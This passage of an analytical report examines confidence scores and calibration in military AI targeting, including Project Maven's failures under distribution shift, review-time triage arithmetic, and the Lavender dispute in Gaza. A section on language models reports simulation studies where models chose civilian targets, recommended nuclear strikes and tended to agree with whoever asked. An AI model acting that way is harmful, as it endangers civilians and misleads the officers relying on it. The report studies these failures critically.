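Suppose a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and mistakenly flags 5% of civilian ones. The share of its alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all vehicles examined that are military. Here are the expected results for 1,000 vehicles.

| | Half are military | One in 50 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
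| Correct alerts | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 95% | 28% |

The share of alerts that are right is db / (db + f(1 − b)), where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate. Both columns describe the same detector. Because launchers are rare, its developers may have tested it on a set of pictures that was half military to get plenty of examples. If so, an alert marked 95% will be right about 28% of the time on a road where one vehicle in 50 is military.

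Someone who knows the new base rate can correct for it. In the test, military and civilian vehicles were equally common, and an alert had odds of 19 to 1 of being right. On the road, the odds that a vehicle is military are 1 to 49 before any alert. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 49, which is 28% again. The correction assumes that the vehicles look the same in both places and that someone has a sound estimate of how many are military. In a war, that estimate is itself intelligence that may be wrong.

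Bateman and Manson discuss an argument for using weaker algorithms at sea that relies on the same arithmetic. People in the field have told Manson that commercial ships and small civilian boats would have time to leave a declared war zone in the Pacific. Nearly every vessel left there would then be hostile, so an algorithm that detects vessels without identifying them might be good enough. The argument depends on whether the civilian boats have left, because treating every vessel in the zone as hostile would mistake any fishing crew that stayed for an enemy, even if it were right most of the time.

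Small error rates also add up over a list. Stadelmann calculates that a model with 95% accuracy per picture has a 78.5% chance of making at least one mistake in 30 pictures, if the mistakes are independent. A commander who approves 30 targets, each accurately rated 95% likely to be correct, should expect one or two to be wrong.

### Detecting what the model has not learned

A model's confidence score can stay high on an unfamiliar picture, so engineers look for other signs that its answer is unreliable. One sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. On a familiar desert scene, five models might all put "launcher" at about 90%. On a snow scene they might return 95%, 85%, 70%, 40% and 20%, because their training data did not constrain their answers on such scenes. Reporting only the average, 62%, would hide this disagreement. Models trained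 on the same pictures can still agree on a wrong answer, because their training data has the same gaps.

Another approach is to compare each new image with the training images. The software reduces the image to a list of numbers that describe its features, measures how far that list is from the training images' lists, and flags the image if the distance is large. A flag means the score may be unreliable, but it doesn't identify the object, and a decoy that looks just like a launcher will not trigger it.

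Stadelmann notes that techniques for estimating a system's uncertainty often need considerable computing power and specialist skill, and that many commercial systems don't include these techniques. Buyers therefore have to ask for them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the user accepts errors in 10% of cases and has 99 pictures with known labels that were not used in training.

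1. Run the model on each of the 99 pictures and note the probability it gives to the true label. Subtract that from one to get a misfit score. If the picture shows a launcher and "launcher" gets 0.80, the misfit is 0.20.
2. Sort the 99 misfit scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. The general rule is to add one to the number of cases, multiply by the share of sets that should be right, and round up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the 90th score is 0.70.
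4. For a new picture, keep every label with a misfit of 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

For a picture that scores 0.55 for "launcher", 0.35 for "fuel truck" and 0.10 for "bus", the method returns the set "launcher or fuel truck". For one that scores 0.93 for "launcher", it returns that label alone. The method works because a new picture from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order of misfit, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. This is true even of a poor model, though its sets will be longer.

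According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, a decision-maker who wants the best average result needs probabilities, while one who wants to limit the worst case needs the set of possible labels. The cautious decision-maker would plan as if the object were whichever label in the set would make a strike most harmful.

The guarantee covers all objects together, so it can hold even when most "military" labels are wrong. In the earlier example of a road where one vehicle in 50 is military, the detector labels 19 military and 931 civilian vehicles correctly. That is 950 out of 1,000, which exceeds a 90% guarantee, yet 49 of the 68 vehicles it labels "military" are civilian. Users can set a separate cutoff for each class if they have enough labelled examples of each. This limits how often the set of labels for a real launcher leaves out "launcher", but it doesn't guarantee what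 share of "launcher" labels are right.

| Method | What it provides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Scores that match actual frequencies on average, in conditions like those of the held-out data | New conditions, and groups whose errors cancel out |
| Ensemble | A warning when models disagree, without a guarantee | Gaps that all the models share |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | A warning that a picture is unlike the training data, without a guarantee | Decoys and other objects that look familiar |
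| Conformal prediction | A set that contains the right label at a chosen rate, averaged over all cases | New conditions, and claims about one class or one picture |

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Recalibration and conformal prediction both assume that future pictures will resemble the held-out ones. When they don't, the mismatch is called distribution shift, and it has happened several times in Maven's history.

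Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy for Maven a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if they count different things. For example, if a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also mislabels 90 rocks as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its alerts are wrong.

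The unit of counting also matters. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the first algorithms assessed each frame of drone video separately. The markings flickered as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next, and analysts soon stopped using the software.

According to American military figures from 2024, Maven's identifications were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Manson has since reported low scores elsewhere. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks, or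 to tell when a tank had lost its turret, so they could not assess battle damage.

The war in Ukraine also showed that retraining helps. Staff collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores then began to recover. But a single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and staff cannot collect images of an enemy's winter offensive before it starts. The estimates are therefore likely to be worst in the opening days of a war, when commanders most want speed.

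Newer figures are scarce. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and has since shown that an algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still much lower than anyone would want, and that on a boat with one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking. There seem to be no comparable figures from the war with Iran. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

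All these figures need careful reading because they rarely come with a definition of success or a count of objects. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no human baseline, and the 84% figure provides one for only one corps. The figures also measure accuracy without including the system's confidence scores. The public record doesn't show whether the scores in the Philippines fell along with accuracy, which would have warned analysts, or stayed at the levels seen in the desert, which would have misled them.

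An enemy who knows which features the detector relies on can deliberately cause a shift through deception, by hiding real launchers and displaying false ones. The images that reach the system are then no longer a fair sample of anything the developers tested. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists deception among the sources of skewed data, along with uneven sensor coverage and social media, and adds that combat data are scarce to begin with.

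Outdated data can make a good estimate wrong even when the image has not changed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, according to which the school at Minab was inside the perimeter of a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A perfectly calibrated model could identify such a building and still have no information about who uses it now. Every database entry needs a date, and confidence in the entry should fall as it ages unless someone has rechecked it.

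### Language models

A language model will answer if a user asks how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this answer is just more text. Training exposes the model to how people express confidence, which differs from how often the model is right.

Stated confidence is still informative, though usually too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, using an analysis plan registered beforehand. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was close, which the researchers compared with US life tables. On the hardest version, the models stated 34.2% when the real chance was 9.6%. On easy tests, such as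 science trivia, most models were underconfident. A reviewer mostly needs the number for hard cases, where it is least reliable.

Models differ widely in how accurately they state their chance of being wrong. On the life-table test, models that reason at length before they answer had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for simpler chat models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best two had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest models at the time, so a test of last year's version does not show how well its replacement will do.

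Khaitan and colleagues' result, from a summer 2026 model, is far worse than any of these averages. The task was much harder, and the model picked the problems itself, which favours problems it had overrated. Similar selection happens when a targeting system searches thousands of objects and puts forward the highest-scoring ones. The scores may look accurate across all objects and still be inflated at the top of the list.

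A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the spread of those probabilities is another signal, besides the stated percentage, of how likely the model is to be wrong. A wider spread means that more continuations were plausible. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that the spread separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. Companies often withhold these probabilities from customers, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out. An armed force could make access to them a condition of purchase.

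Users can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *The Prompt War* (2025) ran each of its military intervention scenarios 100 times. When victory looked likely and the public was supportive, the model leaned further towards invading, and its answers also varied more between runs. A staff officer who asked only once would not have seen that variation.

Changes that should not matter can also alter a model's recommendation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis simulation, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same position in a game between two fictional countries and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. If a recommendation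 changes with the language of the question, any confidence figure attached to one version deserves little weight.

Agreement across repeated runs shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Stadelmann describes a model that was given a riddle that plainly calls the surgeon the boy's father, and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The training data contain many versions of a well-known riddle with that answer. A model that has learned such a pattern may repeat the mistake in 20 runs out of 20.

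Repeated answers are even less informative because, as Manson notes, these models tend to agree with the questioner. An officer who asks "This is a launcher, isn't it?" may get a yes every time. A colleague can easily ask the model the opposite question, "This is a fuel truck, isn't it?" If it says yes to both, neither answer is useful.

Tests of military decisions have found large differences between models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. All three chose civilian objects as targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so 3.47 times per simulation on average and Gemini-2.5 0.90 times, and the models accepted more harm to civilians in later turns than in early ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three newer models play a nuclear crisis against each other. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports that the norm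 against nuclear use did not restrain these models, and that under pressure they reduced their violence but never made concessions. Both studies simulated crises with off-the-shelf models, so they show tendencies but are weak evidence of how a system adapted for a headquarters would behave. They also can't measure calibration, because there are no known correct answers to compare the models' decisions with.

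### A vehicle has an answer, a plan mostly does not

A claim such as "this object is a launcher" is already true or false when the model makes it. Someone can check it later with better imagery or on the ground, and the model makes thousands of similar claims. A probability of 90% therefore has a clear meaning, which is that about 90% of the claims given that probability should turn out to be true.

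The claim "This plan will work" has none of these properties. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no right answer. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on bad reasoning. The commander carries out only one plan and never sees what the others would have done. The enemy also reacts to the plan, which changes the situation the prediction was about.

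Some numbers still belong in planning. CSET separates predictions that follow physical laws from those that involve people, and most plans contain both. Staff can check the probability that an aircraft will reach a target with the fuel it carries. They can also check the probability given for a narrow forecast, such as "this battalion will leave the town within 48 hours", if they make many such forecasts and record the results. They can't do this for the chance that a strike will persuade the enemy to negotiate. If a system multiplies all three into a "74% chance of success", the reviewer can no longer tell which parts were measured and which was a guess.

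Pfaff wants commanders to ask whether people and software together fit the situation well enough to notice errors and adapt. A staff could reasonably review that question every week, but it is little help to an analyst who has one minute to assess one image, for whom a tested probability is still more useful.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Any of the following is a reason to distrust a confidence score until someone has looked into it.

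- Nobody can say which claim the number refers to: that the object is a vehicle, that it is military, or that a strike on it is justified.
- The test pictures came from another region, season or type of sensor, or from before the last software update.
- The test set was half military and the area of operations is not.
- Almost every output scores above 90%, or the scores cluster on round numbers. In Michael and colleagues' life-table test, the chat models gave round figures 91% of the time.
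- The score hardly moves when the image gets worse, or moves a lot when only the wording of the question changes.
- The supplier quotes one overall accuracy figure, with no counts for high scores or for rare objects such as launchers.
- The "correct" labels came from reviewers who had already seen the system's answer. Their agreement then counts as proof that the system was right.
- The system has no way to return "unknown", so a picture of something new must come out as one of the familiar labels.

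## Choosing which recommendations get review time

When a headquarters receives more recommendations than its staff can examine, the staff have to choose which ones to check properly. Confidence scores can guide that choice, but misleading scores can lead to worse choices than picking at random.

A hypothetical headquarters receives 1,000 strike recommendations in a day, and 100 of them are wrong. Its ten reviewers each work 12 hours, which gives them 7,200 minutes in total. They can spend 7.2 minutes on every recommendation, or 30 minutes on each of 240. A 30-minute check catches 80% of the wrong recommendations reviewed, and a 7.2-minute check catches 25%. Any recommendation that nobody rejects goes ahead. A real headquarters would have to measure its own numbers.

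### Skimming everything or checking a few

| How the reviewers spend the day | Errors among the items they open | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Check 240 at random | 24 | 19 | 81 |
| Check the 240 least certain, when scores are informative | 70 | 56 | 44 |
| Check the 240 least certain, when the system is confidently wrong | 10 | 8 | 92 |

Random checking does slightly worse than skimming here. In 30 minutes, a reviewer who checks at random will cover one wrong recommendation and have an 80% chance of catching it, while a reviewer who skims will cover four wrong recommendations and can expect to catch one. Random checks would do better if a skim caught fewer than 19% of errors.

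Skimming every recommendation can also block more sound strikes than checking a random sample, which the table doesn't show. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct recommendations at either pace, skimming blocks 45 sound strikes, while checking 240 recommendations at random blocks 11.

Checking the 240 least certain items catches more errors than skimming as long as those items contain at least 32 of the 100 errors. Reviewers may also find these items hard, because a blurred image is difficult for both the system and a person to read. Even if reviewers' catch rate on these items fell to 50%, they would catch 35 errors and miss 65.

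The last row describes a system whose mistakes have high scores. Suppose its training pictures included no drilling rigs, and that a rig with its mast lowered looks like an uncovered launcher from above. The system scores the rigs at 97% and the real launchers, which are half hidden under netting, at 65%. Reviewers then spend the day confirming real launchers while the strikes on the rigs go ahead without review. Random checking would have left 11 fewer errors, because it doesn't direct reviewers away from the mistakes.

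A headquarters can't tell which of the last two rows describes it if reviewers open only low-scoring items. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of software that hands some cases to human experts, calls this selective feedback, meaning that the system learns only from the cases it refers. The headquarters can fix this by reserving some checks for randomly chosen high-scoring items. If the invented headquarters used 24 of its 240 daily checks this way, reviewers would find about five errors a week among high-scoring items when the scores are informative, and about 16 when they are misleading. With informative scores, moving those 24 checks away from low-scoring items would let through up to five more errors a day.

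### Busy hours and different reviewers

The count of 240 checks is based on recommendations arriving steadily. Ten reviewers complete 20 checks an hour. If 60 doubtful recommendations arrive at once, the last result comes three hours later, by which time a mobile launcher will probably have moved.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the burden of referring a case depends on the experts' workload. A referral to an idle reviewer causes little delay, but one added to a long queue delays everything behind it. An efficient system would therefore refer fewer cases when reviewers are busy. For example, it might refer everything below 90% confidence on a quiet morning and only items below 75% during an attack.

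Referring fewer cases when reviewers are busy makes sense if a mistake in an unreferred case does little harm. In targeting, staff would check a strike marked 80% in the morning but skip the same check in the afternoon because they were busier. A safer rule would hold doubtful strikes until a reviewer is free, even if that means fewer strikes.

Reviewers also differ in what they are good at. An analyst who has studied radar vehicles for years may catch nearly every error about them but few about intercepted phone calls. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers learning who is good at which cases while respecting limits on workload and staffing. Most earlier methods measured expertise beforehand or ignored those limits.

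A headquarters that tried this would need to know which reviewers had been right. In war, that information often arrives late or never, and a reviewer's verdict is a poor substitute because it may be wrong as well.

### When a recommendation is good enough to act on

Let B be the benefit of a right action and C the cost of a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. If a recommendation has probability p of being right, the expected result of acting on it is:

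pB − (1 − p)C

A strike has positive expected value when p, the probability that it is right, is greater than C / (B + C), where B is the gain from a right strike and C is the loss from a wrong one. That fraction is the action threshold. If B is 1 and C is 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. At exactly that probability, 20 strikes would on average include 19 right ones, which gain 19 units in total, and one wrong one, which loses 19.

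The threshold falls when doing nothing is dangerous. If the target is a missile heading for a barracks, B might be 10, and the threshold drops to 0.66. For a target of little importance, with a B of 0.1, it rises to 0.995.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how a commander weighs errors from the recommendations they accept. A commander who accepts recommendations with an 80% chance of being right is treating a wrong strike as no worse than missing four right ones, whether or not anyone has stated that tradeoff.

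Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that the speed and number of decisions should fit the risks of the situation. They point to the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's last defence against missiles, which can fire by itself but does so only under strict conditions. They also cite General Colin Powell's rule that a commander should decide with between 40% and 70% of the information. These percentages are not action thresholds, because a commander with 70% of the information could be almost certain or still guessing.

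An action threshold only works if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a correct strike gains one unit and a wrong one loses 19, and the system scores its recommendations at 0.95 when only 80% are right. Each strike then has an expected result of 0.8 − (0.2 × 19), a loss of three units. Over 100 strikes the expected loss is 300 units, though a commander who trusts the scores would expect to break even.

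The same inflated scores could still be useful for choosing which 240 items to check if they rank the items well, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores. Deciding whether to act on a recommendation, however, requires well-calibrated scores.

The Washington Post described a case from Gaza in which an Israeli unit applied a fixed threshold to a poor estimate. The unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings. Its software counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less got a green light and went to a commander for a decision.

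A soldier in the unit objected that the count missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off or out of power. If 1,000 people normally lived in a district and 240 phones connected, the estimate would be 24%. But if only six in ten of the people present had a working phone, 400 people would be there, and the true figure would be 40%.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a recommendation will go ahead unless a reviewer stops it. When reviewers check recommendations, they stop a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. If a recommendation has probability p of being right, checking it prevents a wrong action with probability (1 − p)d, which avoids a loss of C, and blocks a right action with probability pf, which gives up a benefit of B.

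Value of a review = (1 − p)dC − pfB − cost of delay

If B stays at 1 and C at 19, with d at 0.8 and f at 0.05, a review is worth about 1.48 units when p is 0.9 and 0.10 when p is 0.99, before subtracting the harm from delay. Half an hour spent reviewing the less certain recommendation therefore does about 14 times as much good as half an hour spent on the other.

But a headquarters with an action threshold of 0.95 would not act on a recommendation at 0.9 without reviewing it. If it skips the review, it does nothing, so the review is worth less than 1.48. The next table compares the choices, again before subtracting losses from delay.

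| Probability of being right | Act without a check | Act only if the check finds no fault | Gain from the check over the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −5.00 | −0.48 | None |
| 0.80 | −3.00 | 0.00 | None |
| 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Checks are most valuable for recommendations near the action threshold. If a recommendation is 70% likely to be right, passing a check raises that to only 92%. This is still too low to act on, so the half-hour review is wasted, and staff should drop the recommendation or look for new evidence instead. Checking the least certain recommendations first makes sense only where unchecked recommendations go ahead.

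Delay matters most for recommendations already above the threshold. At an estimate of 0.99, a check is worthwhile only if the target has less than about an 11% chance of escaping in the meantime. At 0.9, delay is no reason to skip the check, because the headquarters would not strike without checking first.

The harm a mistake would do can matter more than how uncertain the recommendation is. For example, a house might be scored at 99.2% and a truck in open desert at 96%, where a wrong strike would do 100 units of harm at the house and 10 at the truck. Both scores are above their action thresholds. A check on the house is worth 0.59 units and a check on the truck 0.27, so reviewers should check the house first, even though its score is higher. This comparison needs calibrated scores, because it depends on the difference between a 0.8% and a 4% chance of error.

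Checks also take different amounts of time. If a second satellite image can settle one case in three minutes and another case needs five hours of work on intercepted calls, the reviewer should compare the gain from each check per minute spent.

### Acting only on what someone has checked

The law does not permit every trade-off that this arithmetic supports. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that military software is helping to turn complex legal and ethical judgements into "numeric thresholds and statistical models". Commanders must judge whether an attack's expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage, and must take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The law also has a rule for cases of doubt, which applies however large B is.

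For the invented headquarters, checking the 240 least certain recommendations is the best of the four options in the first table, but 760 strikes still go ahead without a proper check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require operators to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. Under that rule, the headquarters could carry out at most 240 strikes a day.

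The table below compares four possible rules. Each right strike gains one unit, and each wrong one loses 19. With "informative" scores, 70 of the 100 errors are among the 240 least certain items, and with "misleading" scores, ten are. In the last two rows, the reviewers pick their 240 items at random from the other 760.

| Rule | Wrong strikes, informative scores | Net result | Wrong strikes, misleading scores | Net result |
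|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on all 1,000 without checks | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Check the 240 least certain and act on the rest | 44 | +56 | 92 | −860 |
| Drop the 240 least certain, check 240 others and act on the rest | 22 | +292 | 67 | −619 |
| Act only on items that pass a check | 2 | +183 | 6 | +93 |

The third rule gives the best result when the scores are informative, but it loses 619 units when they are misleading, and only the strict rule still produces a net gain in that case. So a headquarters that hasn't tested its scores where it uses them has a strong practical reason, apart from the law, to require a check before every strike.

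If a wrong strike does more than about 24 times as much harm as a right strike does good, the strict rule does better than the third rule even when the scores are informative.

With informative scores, the strict rule produces about 219 right strikes, compared with 718 under the third rule. If each missed target is a launcher that will fire at a city, B is much larger than one, and the third rule may be better despite its errors. A force in that position can also add reviewers. Each reviewer adds 24 checks a day, and if extra reviewers are available, it is harder to argue that further checks were not feasible.

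### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, has become the main public test of these choices. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

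One of the six, a senior officer Abraham calls B., was the source for the 20-second checks that a target was male. A longer check of the same kind would hardly have helped. B. said that most errors happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and checking for a man's voice can't catch those errors. The share of errors caught, d, was close to zero for civilian men.

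The random sample was a sound way to estimate the average error rate. But it could catch errors only among the few hundred people in it, and its result applied only to the minimum rating that officers required at the time. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets with high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times, a broader definition of a Hamas operative also included police and civil defence workers.

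Lowering the threshold makes the sample out of date. Suppose 10,000 people are above the original threshold and 10% of them are wrongly marked. Lowering it adds 5,000 people, of whom 30% are wrongly marked. The list now contains 2,500 errors in 15,000 names, or about 17%, while the official error rate is still 10%.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement on its data technologies, the IDF (2024) pointed out that the media reports relied on unidentified sources.

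Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes. In it, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and set a threshold. The claim about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because an army can require an independent examination that some units skip.

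A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 reported that vetting a target recommended by Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction, and it cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

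Dropping confirmations can matter as much as lowering the score. Suppose a prediction that someone is a militant is 90% likely to be right, and each independent confirmation is four times as likely to appear for a real militant as for anyone else. The odds start at 9 to 1. One confirmation raises them to 36 to 1, or 97%, and a second raises them to 144 to 1, or 99.3%. Among 1,000 people marked as militants, about 100 would be wrongly marked with no confirmations, 27 with one, and seven with two.

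Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds and point instead to the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite the Post's investigation, which supports them only in part. It reports much longer reviews for some targets, but it doesn't report a change in the required score. It also repeats the claim that reviewers checked only whether the target was a man, which Abraham's article had already attributed to the officer who described the 20-second checks. An army could both lower the threshold and rush the checks, since these are separate decisions.

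Commanders are responsible for both decisions. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine, which had published Abraham's report, that how armies use such systems comes down to "human decisions". A changed threshold is harder to notice than a careless approval, because it affects thousands of people at once and may leave no trace in any one person's file. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence suggests these tools were meant to provide speed more than accuracy. The introduction to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with two researchers, cites an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law.

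Some of Abraham's sources defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer said only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time, and that it was better to accept the margin of error for junior militants.

Under the formulas, a strike on a junior militant requires more certainty than a strike on a senior one. A junior militant is a less valuable target, so B is smaller, which raises the action threshold. Bombing the wrong home does just as much harm when the intended target is junior. If a junior target isn't worth checking, then by the same calculation he should not be struck.

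The army also seems to have had enough staff for longer checks. The Post reported that the Israeli targeting centre had about 300 staff early in the war, working around the clock. If half of them had spent 12 hours a day reviewing the 37,000 people Lavender had marked at its peak, they could have given each person a 30-minute check in about ten days. Five-hour checks would have taken more than three months.

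## Showing uncertainty to the reviewer

The screen may show a reviewer the system's confidence in a recommendation as a number, a phrase or a coloured bar, or it may not show it at all. Most experiments have found that this choice has little effect on how many decisions people get right. Several found that it changes other things, such as how readily people call an object hostile, which of two acceptable options they take, and whether they look anything up for themselves.

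### Seven ways to show the same doubt

Suppose a detector gives a vehicle a 62% chance of being a launcher, 33% of being a fuel truck and 5% of being a bus. A designer could show any of these probabilities on the screen.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Launcher, 62%" | Exact, and easy to compare with an action threshold | Takes effort to interpret, and looks precise even if nobody has tested it |
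| Words | "Probably a launcher" | Quick to read | Often too few steps to separate 90% from 99% |
| Bar | A bar 62% full | Readable at a glance | Hides small differences |
| Dots | Six of ten dots filled | Turns a probability into something to count | Rounds the score |
| List of labels | "Launcher or fuel truck" | Names the alternative to check for | Gets long when the system is very unsure |
| Warning only | "Low confidence: check" | Keeps the screen clear the rest of the time | Reviewers may take no warning as approval |
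| Nothing | The image and its sources | The reviewer forms an independent view | No help in deciding where to look first |

Numbers are the usual way to show uncertainty, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators for chatbots, notes that people can find them hard to interpret and act on. The format may matter less than how many steps the scale has. *Displaying Uncertainty* compared blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers and combinations of these, and found few differences between formats, but people did better when the scale had more steps. They also largely agreed on what the icons and phrases meant.

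A ten-dot display is too coarse for the confidence scores that matter most in targeting. If the software rounds to the nearest 10%, scores of 96% and 99.9% both fill every dot, although the first is 40 times as likely to be wrong. Showing the chance of error, as "1 in 25" or "1 in 1,000", would make that difference visible.

The designer must also choose which probability to show. *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations* describes a game in which players decide whether to destroy objects that may be missiles, birds or planes. Some displays showed the most likely class and another showed the chance that the object was a missile. If one object is 40% likely to be a missile, 35% a bird and 25% a plane, and a second is 45% likely to be a bird, 40% a missile and 15% a plane, a screen with only the most likely class would label the first a missile and the second a bird, even though both are equally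 likely to be missiles.

A list of labels avoids that problem. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that a list may show more clearly than a single label that several answers fit the evidence. It also argues that theory does not establish how a person should best use the list. A reviewer who sees "launcher or fuel truck" still has to choose between them.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists of possible answers in a preregistered randomised trial. One kind of list grew longer when the model was less sure, and the other always had the same length. Both came with the same guarantee of how often they would contain the right answer, but people were more accurate with the lists that varied in length. The trial compared two kinds of list, so it does not establish that a list works better than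 a number for showing uncertainty.

A warning that appears only when the confidence score is below a set level will not appear when the system is confidently wrong. Showing no score avoids misleading the reviewer, and is safer where nobody has checked the scores. In their West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues conveyed confidence by describing the system's past testing, but such a description cannot help a reviewer tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

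### A small gain from very good estimates

The best evidence that showing uncertainty can help comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to make predictions about strangers from short descriptions, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group worked alone, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone answered 40 questions and learned after each one whether they were right.

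The group that saw uncertainty estimates with the predictions was more accurate than the group that saw only predictions, but the difference was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, adding the uncertainty estimate raised accuracy about a quarter as much as adding the prediction did. The group that saw uncertainty estimates also had confidence that better matched their accuracy, and they took no longer to decide.

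These estimates were better than any a deployed system could produce. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the model on them and used the spread of its answers as the uncertainty. They then used the true answers to calibrate the estimates before showing them to anyone. The paper says that using this method without the true answers would be "reckless and naive". An armed force should therefore expect a smaller benefit, or none, from estimates it cannot calibrate this way.

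In a second experiment, 600 other people saw the uncertainty either as a needle on a scale or as dots, and either as a single value or as a range. None of these choices made a detectable difference to accuracy.

Very few participants did better than the AI they were using. In the first experiment, two of the 150 people who saw only predictions did, as did seven of the 148 who also saw uncertainty estimates. Nearly everyone else would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Marusich and colleagues suggest that this is because people and the AI had the same information.

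### Why people can use a score well and gain nothing

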